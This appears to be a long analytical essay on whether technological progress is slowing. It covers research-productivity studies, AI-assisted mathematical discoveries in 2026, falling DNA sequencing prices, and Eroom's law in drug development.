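When a technology improves exponentially, even a large error in estimating its ceiling makes only a modest difference to when it gets there. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, it would improve by a factor of 10⁹ in 19 years and 10¹⁷ in 36. The two estimates of its headroom therefore give dates only 17 years apart, although they differ by a factor of a hundred million.

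Karnofsky's ceiling is so distant that some readers told him, in effect, that it wouldn't matter for a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he answers that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer the present growth rate has only just begun. The readers' objection is reasonable for a forecast of the next few decades, unless growth speeds up. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20.

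The limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy is therefore irrelevant to a forecast for 2035, and Landauer's limit probably is too. If the energy efficiency of chips doubled every two years, it would take 43 years to achieve the three-million-fold improvement that Landauer's limit allows, and 15 years to reach the 200-fold limit on present chip designs. Dettmers's wall would arrive by the end of 2027, so whether he is right matters far more to a ten-year AI forecast than whether the final ceiling is 10²⁴ or 10³³ times higher than today.

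## The view that progress is not running out

Some economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. Other writers accept that every method eventually yields less, but expect a better one to replace it or AI to take over much of the research.

### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and his co-authors inferred research productivity by comparing growth with research input. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They used patents to count ideas, and matched them to nearly all private American employers between 1977 and 2021 using confidential Census records. Their patent counts stop at applications from 2016 because the patent office can take years to grant a patent.

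They first divided the number of patents by R&D spending, corrected for general inflation. By the end of the period, this ratio was about 1.5 times its starting level. Dividing spending by wages instead, as Bloom and his co-authors did, would show a smaller increase in research input and therefore an even larger rise in patents per unit of input.

Among listed companies alone, patents per R&D dollar fell. Bloom and his co-authors used listed companies for their firm-level figures, so the choice of firms may explain part of the disagreement. Listed companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30% as software and service firms patented more.

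Fort and colleagues also estimated how a company's patent output changed with its research budget. A 10% increase in R&D came with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more by the 2010s. Returns still diminish within each company, since even at the later rate, doubling the budget would bring only about 39% more patents.

In another test, less favourable to their view, they checked whether companies' average patenting had declined after allowing for changes in research input. They found a clear decline with only two of 18 combinations of measures, but one of those two used the most obvious measures, ordinary patent counts and R&D spending.

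They found no weakening in the second step, from ideas to growth. If a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The part of growth that patents did not account for rose until the early 1990s, then fell back to about its late-1970s level.

### Why growth could slow anyway

An essay in the magazine Asterisk, based on a 2025 draft of the same study, illustrates how growth can stall even while researchers keep producing good ideas. If plant breeders keep producing better seed, but farmers haven't heard of it or think it too risky to try, yields will stagnate, and an economist who measures ideas by yields will conclude that the breeders have run out of ideas.

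The essay blames weaker competition. A country's productivity depends on how good its companies are and on how much of the market the best ones win. Ryan Decker and colleagues, whose work the essay describes, found that the average American company's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive companies gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the loss of economic dynamism to lagging companies no longer catching up with the leaders. Fort and colleagues likewise suspect that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the owners of those ideas have become better at keeping rivals out.

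Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, propose a different cause. Using Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the extra revenue from another dollar of accumulated research had doubled since the 1970s. Because a company should keep investing until the return just covers the cost, the researchers looked for a cost that had risen. Interest rates and the after-tax price of R&D had fallen, which left the speed at which research loses its commercial value. They concluded that rivals must be making each other's products obsolete faster. For example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program introduced in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals and lost its lead after Lotus brought out a better design in 1983.

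A company accumulates less useful knowledge from the same spending when its research becomes obsolete faster. If it spends $10 million a year on research and the results lose 10% of their value each year, its stock of useful knowledge levels off at $100 million. At 30% a year, it levels off at $33 million. In a later version, Ando and colleagues argue that this slower build-up reduces what research contributes to productivity growth.

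They also ask why managers kept raising R&D budgets if research productivity in companies was falling by 8–10% a year, as Bloom and his co-authors estimated. One possible answer is that markets were growing. An improvement that costs more to find can still be profitable if more customers buy it.

### Are patents a fair count of ideas?

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of innovation because companies keep many inventions secret, and a patent may protect anything from a new kind of engine to a slightly different bottle cap. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone and frozen food were breakthroughs by this test. The Asterisk essay reports that breakthroughs per R&D dollar tripled. In the 2026 version of the study, this ratio surges, then falls back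 to a level still above where it started, which is much weaker support for the view that progress is not running out.

The average patent's market value, measured by how share prices move when a patent is granted, has fallen. According to the essay, this suggests that markets reward good ideas less. The value would also fall if the ideas had become smaller. The strengthening link between patents and growth is evidence against smaller ideas, but it doesn't rule them out, because growing companies may simply file more patents.

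Bloom and his co-authors could make a stronger reply, because they define research productivity as a growth rate per researcher, which can fall even when the flow of ideas is steady. If a thousand researchers produce a thousand patents every year, they add 10% to a stock of 10,000 patents but only 5% once the stock reaches 20,000. This is the case where β equals 1 in the growth equation, although nobody has become worse at inventing.

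Fort and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a flow and a growth rate, and answer that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the period, with large swings. But R&D spending roughly tripled, so if λ is 1, the growth rate would also have had to triple for research productivity in Bloom's sense to hold steady.

Weak competition and obsolescence explain little of the evidence on chips. A transistor count doesn't depend on who wins the market, and when a rival's chip replaces an older one, the buyer gets more transistors. The new studies therefore cast more doubt on the figures for companies and the whole economy than on those for single technologies, which are the ones needed to forecast sequencing prices or qubits.

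### When one method replaces another

One argument is that when researchers exhaust one approach, they find another, as happened repeatedly with the density of Intel's chips. A forecaster who fits a curve only to the first approach will predict a limit that the second exceeds. Fort and colleagues see a similar pattern in patents, where breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, collapsed, and then began to recover as companies combined those inventions with other products. They also cite research on medicines, which found that chemists discovered fewer new molecular building blocks but made up for it by combining known ones.

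Matrix multiplication is a very clear example of how misleading a period of slow progress can be. Computers spend much of their time multiplying square tables of numbers. For large tables with n rows and n columns, the number of operations needed by the best possible method grows roughly as n to the power ω. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Between 1969 and 1990, researchers cut the best known exponent from 2.81 to 2.38. Six improvements after 2010 reduced it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024.

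In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a method with an exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25. The drop was about fifty times as large as the previous six improvements combined, in a subject that had looked nearly exhausted that summer. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the method among dozens of new results in theoretical computer science.

The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *Hundreds of Years of Research, a Week of Discoveries* (2026) that OpenAI announced a proof in November that no method can beat the new one within the model of computation it studied. If the proof holds up, there is a real limit, but the exponent could fall well below where it had seemed stuck. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that nobody has yet found a case where the October method is faster in practice.

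The tendency of new methods to replace old ones is a weak basis for predicting progress by a given date. Researchers usually cannot identify the next method in advance, and if it arrives twenty years late, progress will be slow in the meantime. It may also take more research effort to find than the last one did. Progress would then continue, but research productivity would still fall, as Bloom and his co-authors would expect.

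### AI as a new research input

The number of people who can be trained as researchers is limited, but a company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computers allow. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, rates the leading models in his field as at least equal to "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that he spent a day with one on routine work that would once have taken weeks.

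This argument can hold even if ideas are getting harder to find. If β stays the same and research input suddenly grows tenfold, progress speeds up. The pace of progress then depends on how fast the new input keeps growing, which matters most where AI helps to improve AI.

Mathematics is the best test so far. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that by December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. OpenAI's October release, which also contained the new matrix method, included results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

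AI has solved more than the problems that need only a counterexample, which might be easier because one exception disproves a general claim and computers are good at searching. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also by Mowshowitz.

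The work was also cheap. For the October release, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failed attempts was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

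The same release also leaves more than 90% of the problems without a published result, and OpenAI has not released data on which ones its model tried and failed to solve. Such counts are also hard to extrapolate, because a fixed list runs out. If AI solved 25 problems every six months from a list of 100, none would be left after two years, and the number of new solutions would drop to zero however good the models had become.

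Continued progress would then depend on new questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians replenish slowly while struggling with the old ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, warned in an open letter that AI companies could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. In at least one encouraging case, OpenAI disproved a geometric conjecture from 1946, and a week later human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

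### Beyond mathematics

In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes of pace in several fields. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in pace for algorithms whose efficiency people have tracked for years.

| What METR tracked | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
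| Flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no visible change of pace |

The number of discoveries can grow faster than the number of important ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of known software flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10%. However, attacks can come long after a flaw becomes public.

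The mathematical part of the study was soon out of date, because METR counted only three AI solutions from several famous lists of problems before the October results and the Riemann proof. The baseline was unreliable even in August. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a well-known website between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years before anyone updated the site.

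The flat results for algorithms are harder to explain. Improving a chess program requires no laboratory, and a computer can test each new version by playing thousands of games. METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI searches for security flaws, that models may be better at some kinds of problem than others, that AI companies may keep their discoveries secret, or that the records may be too poor to show a change. Until somebody finds out which of these explanations matters most, the speed-up in mathematics is uncertain evidence that other work will speed up, even work done entirely on computers.

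It is weaker evidence for fields that depend on physical experiments. A computer can check a formal proof by itself, but a drug developer has to wait to see how patients respond, and a quantum engineer has to make a chip before measuring its errors. Suppose a project spends 20% of its time on thinking and 80% on experiments that have to follow one another. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would finish only 1.25 times as fast. AI could save more time by choosing fewer, better experiments, but somebody would still have to run them.

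## Is reading DNA still getting cheaper?

Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the end of 2019. Several companies now advertise it for $100 or less. Most of the fall came in short bursts, separated by years when the price barely changed. Whether sequencing is still getting cheaper therefore depends on which year the comparison starts from and whose price it uses.

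### How the machines work

Most laboratories use sequencing by synthesis, in which a machine reads a strand of DNA by detecting each base that an enzyme adds while copying it. A pairs only with T, and C only with G, so if the enzyme adds a T to the copy, the original strand has an A at that position.

Laboratory staff first have to prepare the sample. They break the DNA into fragments, repair the ends, attach short known sequences called adapters, and copy the result. This has usually taken most of a day, according to Illumina's *Now that NGS is more affordable, how can we make it easier?* (2025), an article by the largest maker of sequencing machines. An Illumina machine then works as follows:

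1. The fragments stick by their adapters to a glass slide called a flow cell, which has billions of tiny wells. An enzyme copies each fragment until its well holds a cluster of identical strands, bright enough for a camera to see.
2. The machine washes in all four bases, each carrying a dye and a chemical block. The copying enzyme, a polymerase, adds one matching base to every strand, and the block stops it from adding a second.
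3. The machine rinses away the leftovers, shines a laser on the flow cell and photographs it. The dye shows which base each cluster has just gained.
4. Another wash removes the dye and the block, and the machine returns to step 2.

After about 150 cycles, the machine usually reads another 150 bases from the other end of each fragment. It can't read much further from either end because some strands in a cluster miss a cycle while others run ahead, which gradually blurs the signal. The cost of a genome depends mainly on how many clusters share each wash and each photograph.

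Ultima Genomics, a Californian company, replaces flow cells with large open silicon wafers because the semiconductor industry already makes them cheaply. According to the trade site Biocompare, Ultima's machine adds one type of base at a time, without a block, and only a fraction of the bases carry a dye. This is faster and uses less of the expensive chemicals, but it makes repeated bases harder to count. If a fragment contains AAAAA, the polymerase adds five Ts at once, and the machine has to estimate from the brightness whether there are five or six.

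Other methods read single molecules. PacBio's machines track one polymerase as it travels repeatedly around a loop of DNA, then average the repeated readings to get long, accurate reads. Oxford Nanopore's machines pull a strand through a tiny pore and measure changes in the electric current. Roche also uses pores, but its method, sequencing by expansion (SBX), first converts the DNA into a synthetic molecule roughly 50 times as long (LabMedica, *New Sequencing Platform Delivers Same-Day Whole-Genome Results*, 2026). The extra length spreads the letters out, which makes each one easier to read.

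### Twenty-five years of prices

The NHGRI series is the longest record of sequencing costs. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives its figures from 2001 to May 2022. The table adds prices from two manufacturers and the halving time for each period.

| Source of the price | Period | Price of a genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHGRI | September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
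| NHGRI | October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| NHGRI | October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 4.0 years |
| NHGRI | July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $562 | 5.3 years |
| Illumina | 2010 to 2015 | $20,000 to $1,000 | 1.2 years |
| Illumina | 2015 to 2025 | $1,000 to $200 | 4.3 years |
| Ultima | February 2024 to October 2026 | $100 to $60 | 3.6 years |

The price of reading DNA fell fastest when the sequencing centres replaced Sanger machines with ones that read millions of fragments at once. The price per base fell faster than the price per genome, because the new machines had to read each part of the genome more times.

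The slowdown began well before 2015. From late 2011 to April 2015, the price fell at a rate of one halving every four years. It then dropped by two-thirds in a single quarter, when the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. A curve fitted in April 2015 would have missed this drop. Illumina's halving time of 1.2 years for 2010–2015 averages over the early fall, the slow stretch and the final drop.

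The NHGRI figures are also indirect estimates. For most of the period, the centres read few whole human genomes. NHGRI calculated the price from the cost of a million bases in whatever they were sequencing, which included chickens, sea urchins and tumours. The later figures fluctuate too, from $851 in November 2021 to $454 in February 2022 and $562 that May. If the last period ended in February instead of May, its halving time would be about four years.

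According to Ultima Genomics (2025), its price fell from $100 to $80 in the year after the 2024 launch. A new wafer with twice as many reads then brought it to $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026). The halving time is 3.6 years, only slightly shorter than Illumina's over the previous decade.

The trend looks different if one follows the cheapest seller instead of a single company. GEN's *The NGS Race Is On* reports that in 2022 Illumina announced a new machine, the NovaSeq X, that would read a billion bases for $2, 59% less than its predecessor. Reading a billion bases on the old machine therefore cost about $4.90, or $490 for the 100 billion that manufacturers count as a genome. The lowest advertised price per genome fell from $490 in autumn 2022 to $60 in October 2026, halving about every 16 months, nearly as fast as in 2010–2015. But almost all of that acceleration came before March 2024, as Illumina's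 new machine and then Ultima's first one cut the price from $490 to $100. The price has fallen much more slowly since, as it did after 2015.

These prices are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices in the United States rose by more than a third between 2015 and 2025, so Illumina's real price halved a little faster than the table shows.

### What laboratories actually pay

An advertised price per genome usually covers the chemicals and disposable parts, and assumes a full run. *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), a post on the sequencing blog Omics! Omics!, describes how Roche arrived at $150 a genome for its SBX machine, the Axelios 1. A four-hour run costs $2,400 and reads 16 genomes. A hospital with only four patients waiting still pays $2,400, or $600 a genome. The price also assumes that the laboratory uses each sensor chip 20 times. Roche showed that few chips fail before then,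 but did not say who pays when one does.

Laboratories also read more DNA than the advertised 30x. Some samples get more reads than others, so if the average were 30x, about half would fall short. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes a project with DNA from about 900 people, in which the first 161 samples averaged 43.8x with a spread of 15%. If the spread followed a bell curve, about 98% of the samples reached 30x. That safety margin took 46% more reads than a 30x average would.

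The largest omitted cost is the sequencing machine. NHGRI spreads equipment costs over three years, and the following table does the same for a laboratory that reads 2,000 genomes a year, or about 40 a week. The table leaves out staff, repairs and sample preparation.

| Machine | Advertised price per genome | Price of the machine | Machine cost per genome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina NovaSeq X Plus | $200 | $1,250,000 | $208 | $408 |
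| Roche Axelios 1 | $150 | $750,000 | $125 | $275 |
| Ultima UG200 Ultra | $60 | $1,250,000 | $208 | $268 |
| Complete Genomics DNBSEQ-T7+ | $100 | $800,000 | $133 | $233 |
| Element VITARI | $100 | $689,000 | $115 | $215 |
| Ultima UG200 | $60 | $850,000 | $142 | $202 |

Machine prices for Illumina come from MedTech Dive, and those for Roche come from a Reuters report on cash.ch, *Roche macht Illumina bei Gensequenzierung Konkurrenz*. The rest come from announcements by Ultima Genomics, Complete Genomics (2026) and Element Biosciences. Element planned to start shipping the VITARI in the second half of 2026.

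At this volume, the $60 genome costs more than $200 on either Ultima machine, and the larger one is more expensive per genome than Element's, despite its lower advertised price. At its full capacity of 60,000 genomes a year, the UG200 Ultra would add only $7 to the cost of each. Baker estimates in *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* that Element's machine can read about 5,500 genomes a year, which would add $42 to each.

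Few laboratories can fill the biggest machines. *Who's Going to Buy Roche Axelios?* (Omics! Omics!, 2026) reports that directors of university laboratories were in no hurry to buy one, and some may find that the new machines read more DNA than they need. Laboratories can instead send samples to a company that fills its machines with work from many customers, but the company adds its own costs and profit to the price. One researcher's guide, *Sequencing Costs*, recommended budgeting $3 per billion bases in August 2025, or $300 a genome, excluding sample preparation. Illumina was then advertising $200 a genome and Ultima $80.

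Large customers may pay less than the list price. Gene by Gene, a testing company, told Ultima that it handles more than 100,000 whole-genome samples a month, and a customer of that size can bargain. Small laboratories probably pay more than the list price.

### Why the price stopped falling so fast

The cost of sequencing may have fallen slowly after 2015 because engineers had used up the easy improvements to Illumina's method. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the HiSeq X Ten used much the same chemistry as earlier machines, and that its gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Later gains have come from better cameras and more closely packed wells. Illumina (2026) announced in February that it would raise the output of its largest flow cell by 40% over 18 months. If the flow cell's price stays the same, a genome will cost about $143, which corresponds to a halving time of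 about three years. That may overstate the improvement, because Omics! Omics! reports that many laboratories already get close to the new output from the current flow cell.

The other possible reason is weak competition. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024) puts Illumina's share of the sequencing market at roughly 80%, and the Reuters report in cash.ch gives it about 70% of sequencing systems. Patents helped protect this position. The Pharma Letter's *Illumina ordered to pay $334 million in DNA sequencing trial* mentions that Illumina had won a ban on American sales of some products from BGI, the Chinese group that owned Complete Genomics. In the trial, a jury found that Illumina had infringed two of Complete Genomics' patents and invalidated three of Illumina's own. Other important Illumina patents were due to expire in the year Ultima announced its $100 genome, according to Progress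 Educational Trust.

Illumina's profits suggest that it could have charged less than $200 and still covered its production costs. Illumina (2026) reported a gross margin of 69.4% for the third quarter of 2026, excluding tariff refunds. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. If a $200 genome earned the average margin, Illumina would spend about $61 on making the materials. PacBio (2026) reported a margin of 36% for the same quarter. At PacBio's margin, the same materials would sell for $96, close to what Element and Complete Genomics charge. This estimate is crude because the averages include machines and services, and the companies also have to pay for research out of the margin.

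The timing of the 2022 price cut fits both explanations. Ultima announced its $100 genome that spring, and Illumina presented the NovaSeq X in September. Illumina could not have developed a new machine and new chemistry in four months, so Ultima's announcement did not cause the technical advance. The prospect of rivals may still have influenced when Illumina launched the machine and how much it charged.

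Customers have been slow to move to cheaper machines. Illumina still quoted about $200 in August 2025, a year and a half after Ultima's launch. Catharine Aquino, who heads genomics at a laboratory shared by two Zurich universities, compared changing machines to switching to another type of phone and having to reinstall everything. Element has accused Illumina in court of locking in hospitals and research institutions by threatening to take away their discounts. A federal judge in California dismissed the first version of the claim in May 2026, partly because Element had not shown that Illumina made exclusive agreements (Koenig, 2026, *Illumina Ducks DNA Sequence Rival's Antitrust Suit, For Now*). Element revised the claim, and Illumina replied that its discounts were legitimate and did not block competition (Perlman, 2026, *Illumina Looks To Duck DNA Rival's Renewed Antitrust Case*). The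 judge let the revised version go ahead in November (Koenig, 2026, *DNA Sequence Rival 'Cures' Antitrust Claims Against Illumina*), which means only that Element may try to prove its claims.

Weak competition probably explains much of the gap between $200 and $100. It explains less of the plateau as a whole, because the companies that undercut Illumina mostly used new designs that took years and a lot of money to develop. Ultima had 350 employees and had raised almost $600 million before it announced its first machine, according to GEN. Illumina's design may have been running out of easy gains, but sequencing as a whole was not. Showing whether research productivity fell would require yearly research spending figures for all these companies.

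### How low could physics let the price go?

An ordinary microscope cannot separate two glowing spots that are closer together than about half the wavelength of light, or roughly 0.3 micrometres. Ultima's newest wafer gives up to 20 billion reads, which would be 1.25 micrometres apart if spread evenly over a standard 200-millimetre silicon wafer. At the optical limit, about 17 times as many spots would fit in the same area, though real machines need some space between them. Omics! Omics!'s *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026) reports that Ultima has been moving towards this limit by putting the DNA on smaller beads. Machines that read DNA electrically, such as Roche's and Oxford Nanopore's, don't have this limit.

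The chemicals are even further from a physical minimum. If each cluster contains a thousand strands, the polymerases add about 90 trillion bases for a 30x genome, which weigh around 50 billionths of a gram. Most of the chemicals a laboratory buys wash past the DNA and become waste. Companies can save money by using less liquid or fewer dyed bases, or by reusing parts. PacBio (2026) announced that its list price fell from about $500 to $345 when it made its sensor chips reusable.

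An Illumina sequencer spends most of its time washing and taking photographs, so polymerases aren't the bottleneck either. Illumina's planned 14-billion-read run takes 20 to 22 hours to read 300 bases of each fragment, or about four minutes per base, while polymerases in living human cells add dozens of bases per second. Faster cycles would spread a machine's price over more genomes, but doubling the speed of a fully loaded UG200 Ultra would save only about $3.50 per genome.

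Reading each position many times is harder to avoid. Fragments land at random, and everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. At an average coverage of c, the chance of getting no read from one particular copy at a given position is e^(−c/2). That is about one in 150 at 10x, one in 1,100 at 14x, and less than one in three million at 30x. Even with perfect reads, a laboratory that accepted gaps at one position in a thousand would still need about 14x coverage. Better accuracy could therefore cut coverage from 30x to about 14x, but not to 1x.

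More accurate reads also cost more. Roche's $150 genome uses duplex reads, in which the machine compares both strands of a DNA fragment. According to Omics! Omics!, the analyst Nava Whiteford calculated that a genome from single-strand reads would cost about $30 on the same machine. Single-strand reads may be accurate enough for studies that need only an overall picture of a population's DNA.

None of these limits would keep the price anywhere near $60. Companies could make reading several times cheaper with methods they already use, by packing the spots closer together and wasting less liquid.

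### What a free read would save

Even if reading DNA cost nothing, laboratories would still have to collect and prepare samples, pay staff, run computers, and store and interpret the data. Front Line Genomics points out that these costs need not fall with the price of sequencing. The NHGRI series leaves out most of the cost of analysis, so the cost it reports could keep falling while the cost of getting a patient an answer barely changed.

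These other costs vary greatly. The table shows three possible levels and what a laboratory would save at each if the cost of materials for reading a genome fell from $200 to $60, and then to zero.

| Other costs per genome | Total with reading at $200 | Total with reading at $60 | Total with free reading | Saving from $60 to free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $250 | $110 | $50 | 55% |
| $200 | $400 | $260 | $200 | 23% |
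| $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,060 | $1,000 | 6% |

The first row would suit a very large project that keeps its machines full and does little analysis per person. A laboratory that reads 2,000 genomes a year belongs in the second row or lower, because the machine alone adds $115 to $208 to each genome. The third row is closer to the position of a hospital trying to diagnose a rare disease. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, spending an eight-hour day on one patient's genome adds $800.

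Storage is a smaller cost, but it recurs every year. If a genome takes up 20 gigabytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping it costs $4.80 a year. After about 12 years, a laboratory has spent almost as much on storage as Ultima charges for reading the genome again. Cheaper archives would reduce this cost, and some laboratories might prefer to keep the DNA in a freezer instead.

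Reading is now such a small part of the total cost that cutting its price further has little effect. In the second row, a fall in the reading price from $1,000 to $200 would have cut the total by two-thirds, from $1,200 to $400. As with the mail-order lamp, each further halving reduces the total by a smaller percentage. Going from $60 to $30 would cut it by 12%, and the next halving would cut it by 7%.

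This cost floor can fall. Illumina is developing a method called constellation, in which staff load extracted DNA straight onto a cartridge. The company expects it to cut preparation from most of a day to about 15 minutes. Its analysis software takes around two hours. Machines have also become cheaper, and AI could take over some of the interpretation, which matters most in hospitals. For a hospital in the third row of the table, halving the specialist's time would save $400, nearly seven times as much as making the reading itself free.

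### Are the cheapest genomes as good?

A lower price is not progress if the data are less accurate. The most detailed criticism of Ultima's accuracy comes from its main competitor, Illumina. Illumina (2025) compared its NovaSeq X with Ultima's older UG 100 on a US National Institute of Standards and Technology reference genome whose correct sequence is known in great detail. Ultima's data contained six times as many single-letter errors and 22 times as many errors in insertions and deletions, where a genome has gained or lost a few letters.

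The two companies measure accuracy on different parts of the genome. Ultima uses a "high-confidence region" that leaves out stretches its machine reads poorly, including runs of more than 12 identical letters. Illumina calculates that this region excludes 4.2% of the genome, 1.0% of the variants in ClinVar (a public database that links genetic variants to disease), and 1.2% of the harmful variants in BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer.

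Illumina chose the comparison, ran its own machine and took Ultima's results from a public data set, so its ratios need independent confirmation. The type of error is plausible, however, because Ultima adds bases without a block, which makes repeated letters hard to count. Omitting the block also helps make Ultima's method cheap.

The comparison is also out of date. In February 2026, Ultima introduced a new way of copying DNA before sequencing, which it said greatly improved coverage in medically important regions. This suggests that the older machine did have a weakness there. In October it added paired-end reading, which reads both ends of each fragment and helps place reads in repetitive regions. The Minnesota laboratory wrote that its Ultima benchmark results, obtained before these changes, "met expectations", but a laboratory may expect less for research than a hospital would.

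Accuracy can also improve while the price of a standard 30x genome stays the same. Short reads are hard to place in repetitive DNA, and the $1,000 genome depends on a reference genome, so Wetterstrand and LoTempio call it "the $1000 alignment". PacBio's much longer reads can be assembled with less help from a reference. A 30x genome from PacBio's Revio machine cost around $1,000 before new chemistry arrived in 2024. In May 2026 it cost $345, so the price of PacBio's better genome has recently fallen faster than that of Ultima's cheaper one.

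### How to tell whether the fast decline is back

The NHGRI series ends in May 2022, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace it, because so many companies now sell different kinds of genome. List prices are a poor substitute, and contracts for large public projects would be better evidence if they stated the full price per genome, including the machine, for a fixed coverage and accuracy on the whole reference genome. Precure, a venture of the Mayo Clinic and Thermo Fisher Scientific, plans to use Ultima machines in a project covering a million samples, and its price per genome would be more informative than an advertised price.

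An independent laboratory would also have to run the same DNA on each company's current machine. Otherwise a price cut might only reflect lower quality.

The two possible rates of decline will soon lead to very different prices. If the price of reading halves every 1.2 years, as it did in 2010–2015, Ultima's $60 price will fall to about $17 by the end of 2028. If the price halves every 3.6 years, it will fall only to about $40. One sudden cut before then would not show that the fast decline had returned. The HiSeq X Ten cut the price by two-thirds in three months, but the next halving took more than four years.

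## Does cheaper biology produce more medicines?

Many tools of drug research besides sequencing have become much cheaper. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The labour needed to work out a protein's three-dimensional structure fell at least a thousandfold in fifty years. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) contrasts these gains with the rising cost of research per new drug. After inflation, companies spent nearly 100 times as much on research for each new drug in 2010 as in 1950.

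### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this decline Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall over the whole period.

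They proposed four causes, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, went through with Scannell more than a decade later:

- **Better than the Beatles.** A new drug has to improve on all the older ones, many of which are now cheap. It is as if musicians could sell a record only by outdoing the Beatles.
- **The cautious regulator.** The United States tightened its rules in 1962 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. Later scandals added requirements that regulators rarely dropped.
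- **Throwing money at it.** While drugs were very profitable, companies responded to problems by adding staff and spending.
- **The brute-force bias.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve a molecule's chances of working in people.

Scannell still thinks the list is broadly right for the years up to 2010. He would rename the second cause, because regulators reflect what society expects. He thinks the third has weakened since profits on research began to fall around 2000.

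Cheaper laboratory tools don't address the first two causes. A company could find a new blood-pressure drug for a tenth of the usual cost and still have to prove that the drug is better than a pill that costs a few cents.

Many people say instead that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, which is the "fishing out" explanation for the falling research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured. Scannell and Bosley object that this reasoning is often circular, because people infer from the high cost of finding drugs that the remaining ones are hard to find, then use that difficulty to explain the cost.

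### What has happened since 2010

The decline stopped around the time Scannell and his colleagues described it. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported an upturn, and *Journal Club* (Pande, Richardson and Conde, 2020) put the turning point at about 2010. But Scannell more recently told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010.

The number of approvals has risen. The FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022 and 55 in 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026* (2026). Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, reports 50 for 2024 and 46 for 2025. Approvals averaged about 48 a year over those five years, compared with 38 a year since 2007.

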